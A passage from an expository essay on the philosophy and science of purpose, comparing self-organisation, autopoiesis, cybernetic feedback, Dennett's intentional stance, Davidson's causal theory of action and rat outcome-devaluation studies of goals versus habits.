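| Extropic | Curiosity or lethargy | Playfulness and closeness, or restlessness and loneliness |
| Boundary-protecting | Confidence or anxiety | Feeling safe, or fear and anger |
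| Homeostatic | Feeling well and sated, or ill and unsatisfied | Bodily pleasure or pain |

The motives can conflict. Dempsey, reviewing Ellis's 2005 book *Curious Emotions*, quotes Ellis's example of a runner who wants to finish a race while fatigue, thirst and breathlessness motivate stopping. Ellis also says that an athlete plays in order to win but "also wins in order to play", since winning earns the right to play again tomorrow. If he is right about the player in the tunnel, winning is only part of what she wants.

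Ellis's opponents hold that every motive is, or derives from, a drive towards satiation. He thinks a mistake about chemistry makes this view attractive. When hydrogen reacts with chlorine, the atoms share an electron and end up with less energy than before. The body's metabolism consists of long chains of such reactions. The mistake is to infer that the whole animal must also tend towards the lowest level of activity that will keep it alive. Gravity pulls every brick in a house downwards, yet the bricks in a standing house are not as low as they could be. The way the reactions are connected determines where the whole system settles, even though chemistry governs each one.

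He also cites behavioural evidence. Besides the rats that crossed an electrified grid to explore, he points to findings that chickens would rather peck than eat, and that rats will run on a treadmill for the chance to press a bar. Human infants start exploring at about three months, although eating and sleeping had met their needs until then. Someone on holiday may enjoy sitting around and eating biscuits for a few days and then become restless, even though there are still biscuits to eat.

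One objection is that the restless holidaymaker's case looks like homeostasis again, with activity as the regulated quantity instead of sugar or water. On Ellis's own account of the brainstem, a chemical imbalance rouses a body that has been inactive for too long. Ellis replies that the imbalance is only a signal. The body could balance its chemistry at a lower level of activity, so something else must explain why inactivity disturbs the brainstem, and he thinks it is the organisation of the whole animal.

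The reply works against drive theorists such as Hull, because it shows that the need for activity doesn't come from the need for food. But it doesn't show that extropy works differently from homeostasis, because natural selection could have given animals a preferred level of activity just as it gave them a preferred temperature. Extropy may also explain too much. Ellis says that a complex animal stays active because its pattern can continue only at a high level of energy. If any activity an animal enjoys can count as part of its pattern, no observation could show that it was doing something for another reason. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted how much activity each species needs, but Ellis says little more than that cats can sit around for longer than people.

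### Aims that need something at stake

A related group of philosophers and biologists asks why continuing to exist should matter to a system. The philosopher Hans Jonas found an answer in metabolism. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, whereas an organism exists only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings, so its survival is always at risk and depends on what it does. Jonas concluded that organisms have a concern for their own existence.

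The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly what an organism does to stay in existence, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's enzymes help to build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Each process depends on others in the same network, and together they make the cell a distinct thing. In 2002, Varela and Andreas Weber combined this idea with Jonas's and argued that self-producing systems have purposes of their own. Thompson (2007) takes the idea furthest, writing in *Mind in Life* that "where there is life there is mind". He holds that the self-organising features of mind are an enriched version of those in all living things.

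Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio apply the point to the body's organs. The player's heart pumps blood to the rest of her body and to its own muscle, which would die without it. Her vessels direct the blood and also depend on it. Moreno and Mossio say that a part has a function when it helps maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood, and the noise it makes is a side effect because her body doesn't depend on it.

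A precarious system ceases to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. Vernon and colleagues say living things are precarious because stronger forces around them can easily disrupt them and because they must keep replacing the energy they use. A dead cell soon starts to fall apart, whereas a thermostat can lie in a drawer for a year and still work.

Self-production and precariousness still leave out something that an aim seems to need. Imagine a cell that dies when its energy reserve falls below 1 unit. It has 5 units and is losing half a unit a minute, so it has eight minutes left. If it simply carries on until then, getting closer to death makes no difference to what it does. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore adds adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that take it towards the limits of its survival from changes that take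 it away from them, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. An adaptive cell would respond to the falling reserve before it dropped below 1 unit.

This changed the theory. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) say the common label "autopoietic enactivism" is potentially misleading because the main later ideas extend the original framework and perhaps depart from it.

Barrett questions whether precariousness gives any basis for saying that an organism values itself. Going from "this cell will die unless it acts" to "it matters to the cell whether it acts" looks like a jump. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it keeps burning, but we don't think this matters to the flame. Adaptivity narrows the gap, because an adaptive cell at least responds differently to getting closer to death than to getting further from it. It is harder to say whether this is caring or only resembles it. Supporters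 are still working on the foundations, and Beer and Di Paolo (2023) devoted a paper to precariousness, part of *The theoretical foundations of enaction*.

Another difficulty is that many aims have nothing to do with survival. The player may risk an injury to win, and a hunger striker acts against the needs of her body. Defenders can say that people have other patterns to maintain, such as habits, skills and relationships, which also disappear without upkeep. The player's identity as an athlete might be one of these. That is plausible, but losing an identity isn't dying, so the argument from metabolism no longer supports the claim that something is at stake in such cases.

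### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The favourite example in this literature is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient, towards more concentrated sugar. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, moves by turning long filaments called flagella. When they turn one way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, ending up facing a roughly random direction.

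The cell can't steer towards the sugar. It is so small that it measures the gradient over time instead of between its two ends. Receptors on its surface bind sugar molecules, and chemical tags on the receptors record the concentration over the last few seconds. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer.

Suppose the bacterium swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, with runs of 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. These figures are illustrative but realistic. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres. Including two tumbles of a tenth of a second each, this takes 2.7 seconds, so it advances at about 3.7 micrometres a second. It would cover a millimetre in about four and a half minutes, even though half of its runs go the wrong way.

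In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency, all of which they intended even simple organisms to be able to meet:

1. Individuality. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings through its own activity, as the bacterium does by making its membrane and everything inside it.
2. Asymmetry. The system must be a source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A bacterium drifting in a current doesn't meet this condition by drifting, but it does when it uses its own energy to turn its flagella.
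3. Normativity. The system must regulate what it does according to a norm that it can meet or fail to meet. For the bacterium, the basic norm is staying alive.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. If the player's hands tremble before the match, the trembling comes from her, so it satisfies the second condition. But she isn't regulating it according to any norm, and it would be odd to say that her hands trembled incorrectly.

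Some evidence counts against reading the swimming of *E. coli* as a search for food. The bacterium also swims towards certain molecules that bind to its receptors but that it can't use as food, and the mechanism works just as it does with sugar. The receptors respond to a chemical shape that has usually gone with food in the past. A sceptic could say that natural selection has built a device that finds certain molecules, much as an engineer builds a device that finds a certain temperature.

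The cell's defenders can answer that we should expect mistakes from something with an aim, since a person who follows a mirage is still looking for water. Better evidence for their view is that *E. coli* has other receptors that respond to how well its own energy supply is running, and it changes its swimming accordingly. Here the cell's own condition guides its movement, as adaptivity requires. The bacterium as a whole therefore has a fairly strong claim to meet the third condition, though the claim is weaker for any single run up a gradient if we consider only the sugar receptors.

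*E. coli* also does well on Ellis and Newton's criterion, because when it loses one source of energy it builds the parts it needs to use another. If it has both glucose and lactose, it usually consumes the glucose first. When the glucose runs out, growth pauses while the cell makes the enzymes it needs for lactose, and then resumes.

### Testing the criterion on five cases

The bacterium meets every condition so far, so the harder work is in seeing which conditions the other cases fail.

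| Case | Takes in or replaces parts | Uses another route if one fails | Ceases to exist unless active | Adjusts to threats to its survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Growing crystal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that replaces worn parts | Yes | Depends on the design | No | Only as far as its repairs go |

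The thermostat fails Ellis's test because it "simply quits functioning" when it loses a part. In his view, it works only as a sum of its parts. But a heating controller with a spare sensor that takes over when the first one fails compensates for a missing part. The aim would still seem to be the householder's, not the controller's, and a spare sensor shouldn't change that.

Crystals pose more of a problem. In passages from their 2010 book that Hanna quotes, Ellis and Newton say that mineral crystals are self-organising and appropriate the material they need, but aren't living. A chipped crystal in a saturated solution can grow back its missing corner. If taking in material to continue a pattern were enough, a crystal would have an aim. The problem remains in *Understanding and Self-Organization*, where Newton (2017) says that crystals have both of the properties she names as central to self-organisation: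 recursion (repeating a structure within itself) and the emergence of new properties in the whole.

Ellis and Newton can't exclude crystals just by requiring life, because they explain what is special about life in terms of self-organisation. Requiring precariousness works better, because once a crystal has formed, it can sit on a shelf without doing anything. It doesn't need to keep growing to exist.

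The candle flame is precarious, and it helps to maintain itself. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick and turns to vapour that burns. Hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. The gas in the flame is constantly replaced while the shape stays much the same, and a flame bent by a draught soon straightens. The flame also fits Newton's earlier definition of a dynamical system, which Ellis quotes, since it keeps its pattern while exchanging energy and materials with its surroundings.

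The flame has no alternative, so when the wax is nearly gone, it does nothing different and goes out. In the philosopher Mark Bickhard's terms, as Vernon and colleagues explain them, a self-maintenant system helps to maintain the conditions it needs, while a recursively self-maintenant one can use different processes of self-maintenance as its circumstances change. The flame is only self-maintenant, whereas the bacterium that switches from glucose to lactose is recursively so. The words "as needed" are therefore the most important part of Ellis and Newton's criterion.

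### The robot that Ellis and Newton exclude

Ellis and Newton consider a sophisticated robot built to replace its own parts when they stop working. It keeps its pattern of activity as its parts change, so it seems to meet their criterion. They exclude it anyway because they think it obviously results from causal operations on it, merely reacts, and is "purely externally regulated". This adds the condition that the regulation must come from the system itself. They say little about what that means, and it could mean several things.

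Whether anyone designed the system seems to be the wrong thing to ask, although "self-organising" might mean that nobody did. Ellis grants that an organism's ability to reorganise may have an ordinary mechanical explanation in the development of the embryo, but he says what matters is that the organism then has the ability. If earlier causes don't disqualify an embryo, it's unclear why they should disqualify a robot. And if a chemist assembled a bacterium exactly like a natural one, it would swim towards sugar and switch to lactose in the same way, so it would be strange to say that only one of them had an aim.

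External regulation might instead mean ongoing control. Ellis and Newton's example is a living body on life support, whose functions would stop if the machines did. This definition fits a robot that a technician operates remotely, but not one that goes on repairing itself after everyone has left. It also seems to exclude too much, because external control of one function doesn't take away a person's aims. The subjects in the 1993 paralysis experiment depended on a ventilator to breathe, but they were still trying to grip.

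A better reading concerns who sets the standard. An engineer decided how much wear is too much for the robot's motor, and the robot only applies that limit. Newton uses a similar idea in her 2017 paper when she asks whether conscious monitoring of one's own understanding counts as an outside influence. She replies that a person accepts or rejects an interpretation by her own feelings, not by an independent standard. But feelings can't be the test here, because the pressure reflex and the bacterium must also pass it, and nobody supposes that the reflex feels when the patient's pressure is right. The patient didn't choose the normal level of her pressure either, since her genes and history set it.

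Hanna suggests drawing the line at computability instead. He thinks mechanical processes are those that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, could in principle compute, whereas living and mental processes are not computable. This would exclude the robot, since its controller is a computer. But it would also require evidence that something in a bacterium is uncomputable. Hanna points to unprovable truths in arithmetic and geometry, but these are facts about mathematics and don't show that any cell depends on an uncomputable process.

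The group around Varela can offer a more promising condition. The norm comes from the system when the system's existence depends on meeting it. Vernon and colleagues distinguish behavioural autonomy, the extent to which a system sets its own goals and copes flexibly with its surroundings, from constitutive autonomy, which lies in the processes by which it keeps itself in existence. A robot might have a good deal of behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy. If it stops replacing its parts, it breaks down, but the broken robot still exists and someone can repair it later.

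Precariousness can't be the whole of this condition either. An engineer could fit the robot with an explosive that goes off if it stops repairing itself. The robot would then cease to exist unless it kept acting, but it's hard to believe that the explosive gave it an aim. Living things pose problems too. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no activity, and it would be odd if they stopped being organisms during that time.

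Self-production explains what is wrong with the explosive. The explosive threatens the robot from outside, while the robot's motor, frame and spare parts would exist whether or not it ever ran. The bacterium's enzymes and membrane exist because the cell made them, using other enzymes and the membrane it already had. So the most defensible version of Ellis and Newton's extra condition is that a system must produce the parts that do the regulating, and must depend on that production to go on existing. A spore meets this condition because it came from such activity and can return to it.

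This version is a matter of degree. No organism makes everything it needs, and people have to get vitamin C from food. The robot in Ellis and Newton's example takes finished motors from a shelf, so it is near the bottom of the scale. A robot that gathered raw materials, made its own motors and circuits, and changed its behaviour when supplies ran short would be much higher. If Ellis and Newton still called that robot externally regulated, their only reason would be that somebody had built the first one.

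## The rival views: control, prediction and represented goals

Ellis and Newton have trouble excluding the robot that replaces its own worn parts. Other theories of purpose don't have to exclude it, because they don't require a system to make or repair itself. In these theories, purpose depends on how a system steers, how well we can predict it by assigning it a goal, or whether it represents the outcome it brings about.

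### Purpose as steering by feedback

The control view grew out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short essay on purpose in general, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). It equates teleological behaviour with behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Feedback is negative in their sense when signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it.

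Rosenblueth and colleagues start from voluntary movement. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to get the glass to her mouth, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order. They call this a physiological fact and use it to explain why experimenters had learned so little about voluntary action by stimulating the motor cortex. The stimulation activates the output pathways but doesn't "trip a purpose". The 1993 paralysis experiment fits this, since magnetic pulses made the subjects feel their fingers twitch without giving them any aim.

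Their definition of purpose, however, leaves out what is inside the system. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with a target. They admit that this is vague and rely on examples. A clock's designer has a purpose, but its hands aren't heading for any particular final position. A gun can serve its owner's purpose, yet it fires just as well at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

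Suppose such a torpedo finds its target by sound and is 40 metres to the left of a course that would hit a ship. Once a second, it goes through these steps:

1. Microphones on its two sides pick up the noise of the ship's engines.
2. A circuit compares the two signals and estimates the error, meaning the distance between the torpedo's course and the right one.
3. The rudder shifts the torpedo sideways by *k* times the error.
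4. The new position changes the sound at the microphones, and the sequence starts again.

If the ship isn't moving, the error changes like this:

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

When *k* is 0.5, the error halves every second. When *k* is 2.2, each correction overshoots and leaves the torpedo further off than before. In the last column of the table, the ship moves 3 metres to the right every second. The figures are illustrative. A minus sign means that the torpedo is too far to the right.

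| Time | Error in metres, *k* = 0.5 | Error in metres, *k* = 2.2 | Error in metres, *k* = 0.5, moving ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 second | 20 | −48 | 23 |
| 2 seconds | 10 | 58 | 14.5 |
| 3 seconds | 5 | −69 | 10.3 |
| 4 seconds | 2.5 | 83 | 8.1 |

With the moving ship, the error never disappears but settles at 6 metres, where the rudder removes 3 metres each second and the ship adds 3. The patient's pressure reflex left a similar error when it brought her back to 90 mmHg instead of 93. A torpedo that allowed for the ship's movement would do better, and Rosenblueth and colleagues separate predictive from non-predictive behaviour on this basis. An amoeba follows a moving source to where it is now, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be.

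Rosenblueth and colleagues also noticed that growing overshoots occur in people. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may show no obvious problem at rest. But when she carries a glass of water to her mouth, her hand swings more and more widely and spills the water. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This counts in favour of the control view, because the same few lines of mathematics describe both how a purposeful movement succeeds and one way it fails.

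### Torpedoes, marbles and missing boots

Rosenblueth and colleagues chose the torpedo as their example of a machine with an intrinsic purpose. They wouldn't have been troubled by the obvious objection that the torpedo doesn't want to sink anything and is only the instrument of a navy that does. A control theorist can add that the navy's wishes don't explain the torpedo's turns, because it still swings towards the ship if the captain changes his mind after firing.

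That seems right about the steering, but it doesn't give the torpedo anything to lose. Jonas and Varela thought purpose required having something to lose, though a control theorist can deny this. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the same broad classes of behaviour in machines and organisms, although they thought the two differed deeply in structure. They also saw no conflict between purpose and determinism. They thought purpose had been discredited mainly because people had defined it as a cause that comes after its effect. A feedback loop needs no future cause, because the present error drives the correction.

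A marble rolling in a bowl is a harder case than the torpedo. Friction brings it to rest at the bottom, and its distance from the bottom can shrink in much the same way as the torpedo's error. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because they restrict purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself is the source of the energy. But for the same reason they class a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a hawk soaring in search of a rabbit surely has a purpose. An early cybernetic text, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, suggests a better test, in which energy is irrelevant and what matters is whether signals travel round a closed path. The marble fails this test because nothing in it measures its distance from the bottom.

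Behaviour can also be clearly purposeful without feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from its eyes could correct the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues count this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, just after suggesting that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. They could reconcile the two claims by counting as feedback the signals that guided the snake before it struck.

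That doesn't help with a player who searches her bag for boots she left at home, because the missing boots send no signals. The best fix is to say she compares what she finds with a standard she already has, as a thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting. But then something inside her stands for the outcome, and a control theorist who accepts this can no longer define purpose by behaviour alone.

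### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett did define goals by behaviour, but without requiring feedback. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer meant it to, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and wants. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system will do, the system really has beliefs and goals, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

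Dennett imagined Martians who can calculate the movements of every particle on Earth. A woman on the telephone asks her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to buy some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martians can reach the same prediction only by an enormous calculation, so the listener's success looks like magic to them. Dennett concluded that the listener has found a real pattern that the Martians have missed. The prediction would still hold if the husband took a different road, although almost every particle would then move differently.

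A prediction supports attributing a goal only if it is better than the alternatives. The law of gravity predicts more about a falling stone than a desire to reach the ground would, because it also gives the stone's speed. For a simple thermostat, the wiring diagram predicts about as much as the goal does. For the player there is no practical alternative, since nobody can predict her next pass from her neurons. Dennett still didn't treat the thermostat as a different kind of thing from the player. He imagined giving it more ways of sensing and heating the room, and denied that its goal would at some point change from pretend to real.

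Two goals may also predict the player's behaviour equally well, such as wanting to win and wanting to impress her coach. If she stops trying when the coach leaves at half-time, we know she wanted to impress the coach. But if both goals predict the same behaviour in all circumstances, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which one she has. This is hard to accept about oneself, since people often feel sure which of two things they want.

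Dennett also denied that there is a sharp line between original purposes, which a system has in its own right, and borrowed ones, which come from its maker or user. In one of his examples, the owner of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters moves it to Panama, where a local coin sets it off in the same way. Accepting that coin was a mistake in the United States, but it is what the owner wants in Panama. The machine is the same inside, so whether it has made a mistake depends on how people use it.

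Dennett uses a thought experiment to question whether people's goals are any less borrowed than a drinks machine's. A woman who wants to hibernate until the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to carry her capsule, find energy and avoid danger. She can't foresee everything it will meet, so she has to let it set goals of its own, some of which may conflict with hers. If the robot's goals are borrowed because she built it to preserve her, then ours seem to be borrowed too, since natural selection shaped us in ways that preserved our ancestors' genes.

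The argument works well against anyone who thinks a system can't have aims of its own if something else explains its design. It works less well against Moreno and Mossio or Di Paolo, who would look at whether the robot makes and maintains itself, not at where it came from. Another objection is that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. Dennett accepted that nobody had these purposes in mind, but thought selection can still provide a reason for an organ to be the way it is.

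We can predict a remote-controlled football robot very well by supposing that it wants to score, although it is the operator who wants to score. Dennett could answer that we should also predict what will happen if the radio link fails. The robot will stop, whereas the operator will look for another robot. When we include such cases, we predict better by assigning the goal to the operator.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder problem. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast list its programmers prepared. If the list is long enough, no conversation of normal length will reveal that the machine is using one. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on what the behaviour is, and the same seems to be true of having an aim. Even if the list would be too long for anyone to build such a machine, that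 limit on storage doesn't explain what the machine would lack.

### Davidson's climber and the right kind of cause

Suppose the player trains at six every morning. She wants to win, and she also wants to be out before her flatmate gets up. Either wish gives her a reason to go, but she may go only because she wants to win. Davidson argued in 1963 that this is true when her wish to win, together with her belief that training will help, causes her to go and the other wish does not. On the representational view that developed from this, a movement is motivated when states that represent an outcome cause it in the right way.

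Davidson's example of the climber shows why the view needs the words "in the right way". The climber's wish to be rid of the weight on his rope unnerved him so much that he let go. *On deviant causal chains* points out that his belief and his wish both rationalise what he did and explain it causally, yet he let go by accident. According to Brewer, the problem is that the climber's having a reason to let go was causally irrelevant. The thought made him let go by upsetting him, and an equally upsetting thought about something else might have had the same effect.

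A causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. If the player shoots wide and the ball goes in off the referee's back, she shot intentionally and wanted a goal, but she scored by luck. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil distinguishes basic from non-basic deviance. The climber's case is basic because the chain goes wrong before he acts, and this kind of deviance matters most for motivation.

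Requiring an intention as well as a wish might help with the climber, who wanted to be free of the weight but hadn't decided to let go. It wouldn't exclude a similar case in which he decides to let go on the count of three, and the decision so horrifies him that his hand opens on "one". His intention then causes the movement he intended, but the movement is still an accident.

A different remedy, which Keil discusses as the "causal immediacy strategy", requires that nothing come between the mental state and the movement. Taken literally, this excludes every action, because nerve signals always come between them. If we allowed nerve signals but forbade panic or trembling, we would need to explain why excitement can never be part of the right causal route, since the player may depend on her excitement to sprint well.

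It seems more promising to require that the movement would have changed to suit a different aim. If the climber had wanted to lower his companion by one metre, a hand under his control would have let out one metre of rope, whereas a shaking hand would have opened just as before. This is close to the guidance that Frankfurt and Di Nucci require, but it may not be enough either. A surgeon might read the climber's wishes from his brain and move his hand to match them. The movements would suit the climber's aims in every detail, but it isn't clear that he would be the one letting go. If a small device did the surgeon's job, however, we might call it a good prosthesis and say that the climber was letting go.

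Davidson doubted that anyone could fully spell out what "in the right way" means. Keil defends this "defeatism", and *On deviant causal chains* argues that we don't need a general criterion. We can tell without one that the climber let go by accident. But the lack of a criterion is a serious weakness in the theory, which was meant to explain how being moved by an aim differs from merely being caused to move and now relies mostly on that unexplained phrase to do so.

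### Dretske on goals that come from learning

Fred Dretske proposed that an animal's past can supply the right kind of cause. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he distinguished what triggers a movement from what structured the system so that the trigger has this effect. When a room cools, the fall in temperature triggers the boiler. It starts the boiler and not the lights because an electrician wired the thermostat to the boiler.

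When a rat learns to press a lever for food, its successes make its internal states more likely to cause pressing in future. The rat's own past success explains why those states now cause the movement, so Dretske would say that it presses in order to get food. The thermostat has no such goal, because the electrician's purposes explain its wiring. Inborn reflexes don't qualify either, because they come from natural selection among the animal's ancestors, not from its own learning. Dretske therefore draws the kind of line that Dennett rejected. His account also gives a reason to exclude the climber, whose hand didn't learn to open at such thoughts through past success in getting what he wanted.

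One odd consequence is that an exact physical copy of the player, formed by chance a moment ago, would have no aims. She would run and shoot as the player does, but nothing in her past would have shaped her to do so.

Habits raise a more practical difficulty. After an electrician moves a light switch, people keep reaching for the old place for weeks. They do so because it used to work, even though they know it won't turn on the light now. So a person can make a movement because it used to achieve something, without expecting it to achieve anything now. Experimenters have found a way to distinguish, in rats, between actions that persist because of past success and actions that depend on an expected result.

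### Rats that stop pressing for food they dislike

Adams and Dickinson reported such an experiment in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe its design:

1. Hungry rats pressed a lever to get one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived free, whether they pressed or not.
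2. The experimenters took the lever away. They repeatedly made the rats ill after eating one kind of pellet, until the rats refused to eat it.
3. They put the lever back and counted presses, but pressing no longer produced any food.

Rats pressed the lever less if they had learned to dislike the pellets they earned by pressing it than if they had learned to dislike the pellets they were given without pressing.

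There was no food in the test, so the rats couldn't learn there that pressing now led to something nasty and had to rely on what they had learned earlier. The comparison with the free pellets matters too, because both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike something. It seems that something in the rat connected pressing with a particular pellet, and that the pellet's current value affected how much the rat pressed.

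Perez and Dickinson describe this as an interaction between a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the outcome. That is very close to Davidson's account of reasons, but Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, so he would not have accepted the rats as evidence.

The rats' desires are more complicated than this suggests. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then became ill once. The rats pressed less in the test only if they had tasted the solution again after the illness. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without a second taste.

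Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Straight after the session, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to spoil the solution's value. In the test, the immediate injection reduced the second action but not the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the solution again after the illness did perform the first action less. So when a rat stops wanting an outcome, it can perform one action towards that outcome less while continuing another unchanged.

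### How an action becomes a habit

With enough training, rats may go on pressing for a pellet they would refuse to eat. Researchers call this a habit, and usually explain it as a direct link from the situation to the response. Perez and Dickinson propose that the goal and the habit both contribute to each response:

response strength = *I* × *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the strength of the goal-directed system and *h* is the strength of the habit. *I* is 1 if the rat wants the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one rat has a *g* of 0.4 and an *h* of 0.3, and another has a *g* of 0.05 and an *h* of 0.65. Both have a response strength of 0.7, so they press equally often. When the pellet loses its value, the first rat's response strength drops to 0.3 and the second's only to 0.65. An observer who saw only the training could not have told which rat was pressing for the pellet.

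The schedule of rewards makes a difference as well as the amount of training. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. If the chance is one in twenty, a rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute gets two pellets a minute instead of one. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after a certain time has passed. Perez and Dickinson give a standard formula for this:

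rewards per minute = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

*B* is the number of presses per minute, *t* is the interval in minutes, and *a* depends on the experiment. If *t* and *a* are both 1, raising *B* from 20 to 40 increases rewards only from about 0.95 to 0.98 a minute. Rats on interval schedules form habits more readily, and Perez and Dickinson think this is because they experience little connection between how often they press and how often they are rewarded.

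The amount of training needed to form a habit varies widely. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data in which devaluation affected animals differently depending on whether they had earned 120 or 360 rewards. But Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that still pressed less for a devalued pellet after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. These rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and they got some in only about half of the tones. A habit did develop when every tone brought food. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. He also reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed control, so the habit seems to suppress the earlier learning without erasing it.

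Rats trained to press for alcohol also remained sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, according to *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*. But *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats became insensitive within a few sessions when the lever's appearance started each trial.

One animal can show both kinds of control at once. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, heavily trained mice kept pressing for a devalued reward but licked and checked for food less. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing for the devalued food but visited the food tray less often. Asking whether the food motivates such an animal would be misleading, because it motivates only some of the animal's movements.

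Researchers have had much less success producing habits in people. In a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people trained for three days kept pressing a key for a food after eating their fill of it, while people trained for one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits, including attempts to repeat that result.

Other researchers suggested that the task might create habits after a single day, leaving no room for further training to have an effect. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested this on 107 students, 55 of whom trained for one day and 52 for three. They used money instead of food, and devalued one reward by making it cost the students money. The extra training had no effect, and most of the students responded as if they were pursuing the reward. Students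 seemed more habitual if the devaluation had worked less well on them, and some had misunderstood the instructions. Data from two earlier studies showed the same link between weaker devaluation and apparent habit. Someone who keeps pressing for crisps after a large meal may therefore still want them, perhaps to take home, rather than be acting out of habit.

This weakness affects the animal experiments less, because the experimenters can check whether a rat still eats the pellets. A fall in pressing after devaluation is good evidence that the outcome's value was controlling the pressing. If pressing doesn't fall, the animal may be acting from habit or may still want the outcome.

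The rats also show the limits of the other accounts. No pellets arrived during the test, so the goal could not have supplied the guiding signal that the 1943 theory requires. A control theorist would again have to appeal to a standard inside the rat. Dennett can handle the result more easily, since the intentional stance predicts the drop in pressing in one kind of rat and fails to predict the habitual pressing in the other. But he needs the devaluation test to tell the two kinds apart, because they looked the same before it.

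Outcome devaluation can show that a represented goal controls a movement, but not that the goal is the system's own. The experimenters kept the rat hungry, chose the pellets and used an injection to change what it wanted. Its pressing responded to the new value just as it would have if the food had gone off naturally. A computer program that plans using a list of outcomes and their values would also pass the test if someone edited the list.

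### The drug, the reflex and the player

The patient's case is more complicated for Davidson than for the others. On his account, if she swallowed the tablet to lower her blood pressure and it worked as she expected, she lowered her blood pressure intentionally, even though her only movement was swallowing.

The player's heart is hard to fit into the control view because it speeds up before her muscles need more blood and moves her blood pressure away from its usual level. The closest case in Rosenblueth and colleagues' classification is the snake's strike, which is purposeful but has no feedback while it lasts. For Dretske, it matters whether she learned the response, a question that Inui's small study of runners does not settle.

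| View | Drug lowers the patient's pressure | Reflex speeds up the patient's heart | Player's heart races before the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No purpose, because no error signal steers the fall | Purposeful, because feedback corrects the pressure | Purposeful only as preparation for the match, without feedback at first |
| Predictive (Dennett) | No goal, because the dose predicts the fall | A minimal goal at most, because the mechanism predicts about as well | A goal, if her wish to win predicts the rise better than her surroundings do |
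| Representational (Davidson) | An effect of her action if she took the tablet for this purpose | Not motivated, because no belief or desire causes it | Her wish may cause it, but she doesn't do it intentionally |
| Representational (Dretske) | Not motivated, because the drug's chemistry explains it | Not motivated, because it is inborn | Motivated as far as she learned it through its results |

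## Whether an aim can cause anything that physics has not already caused

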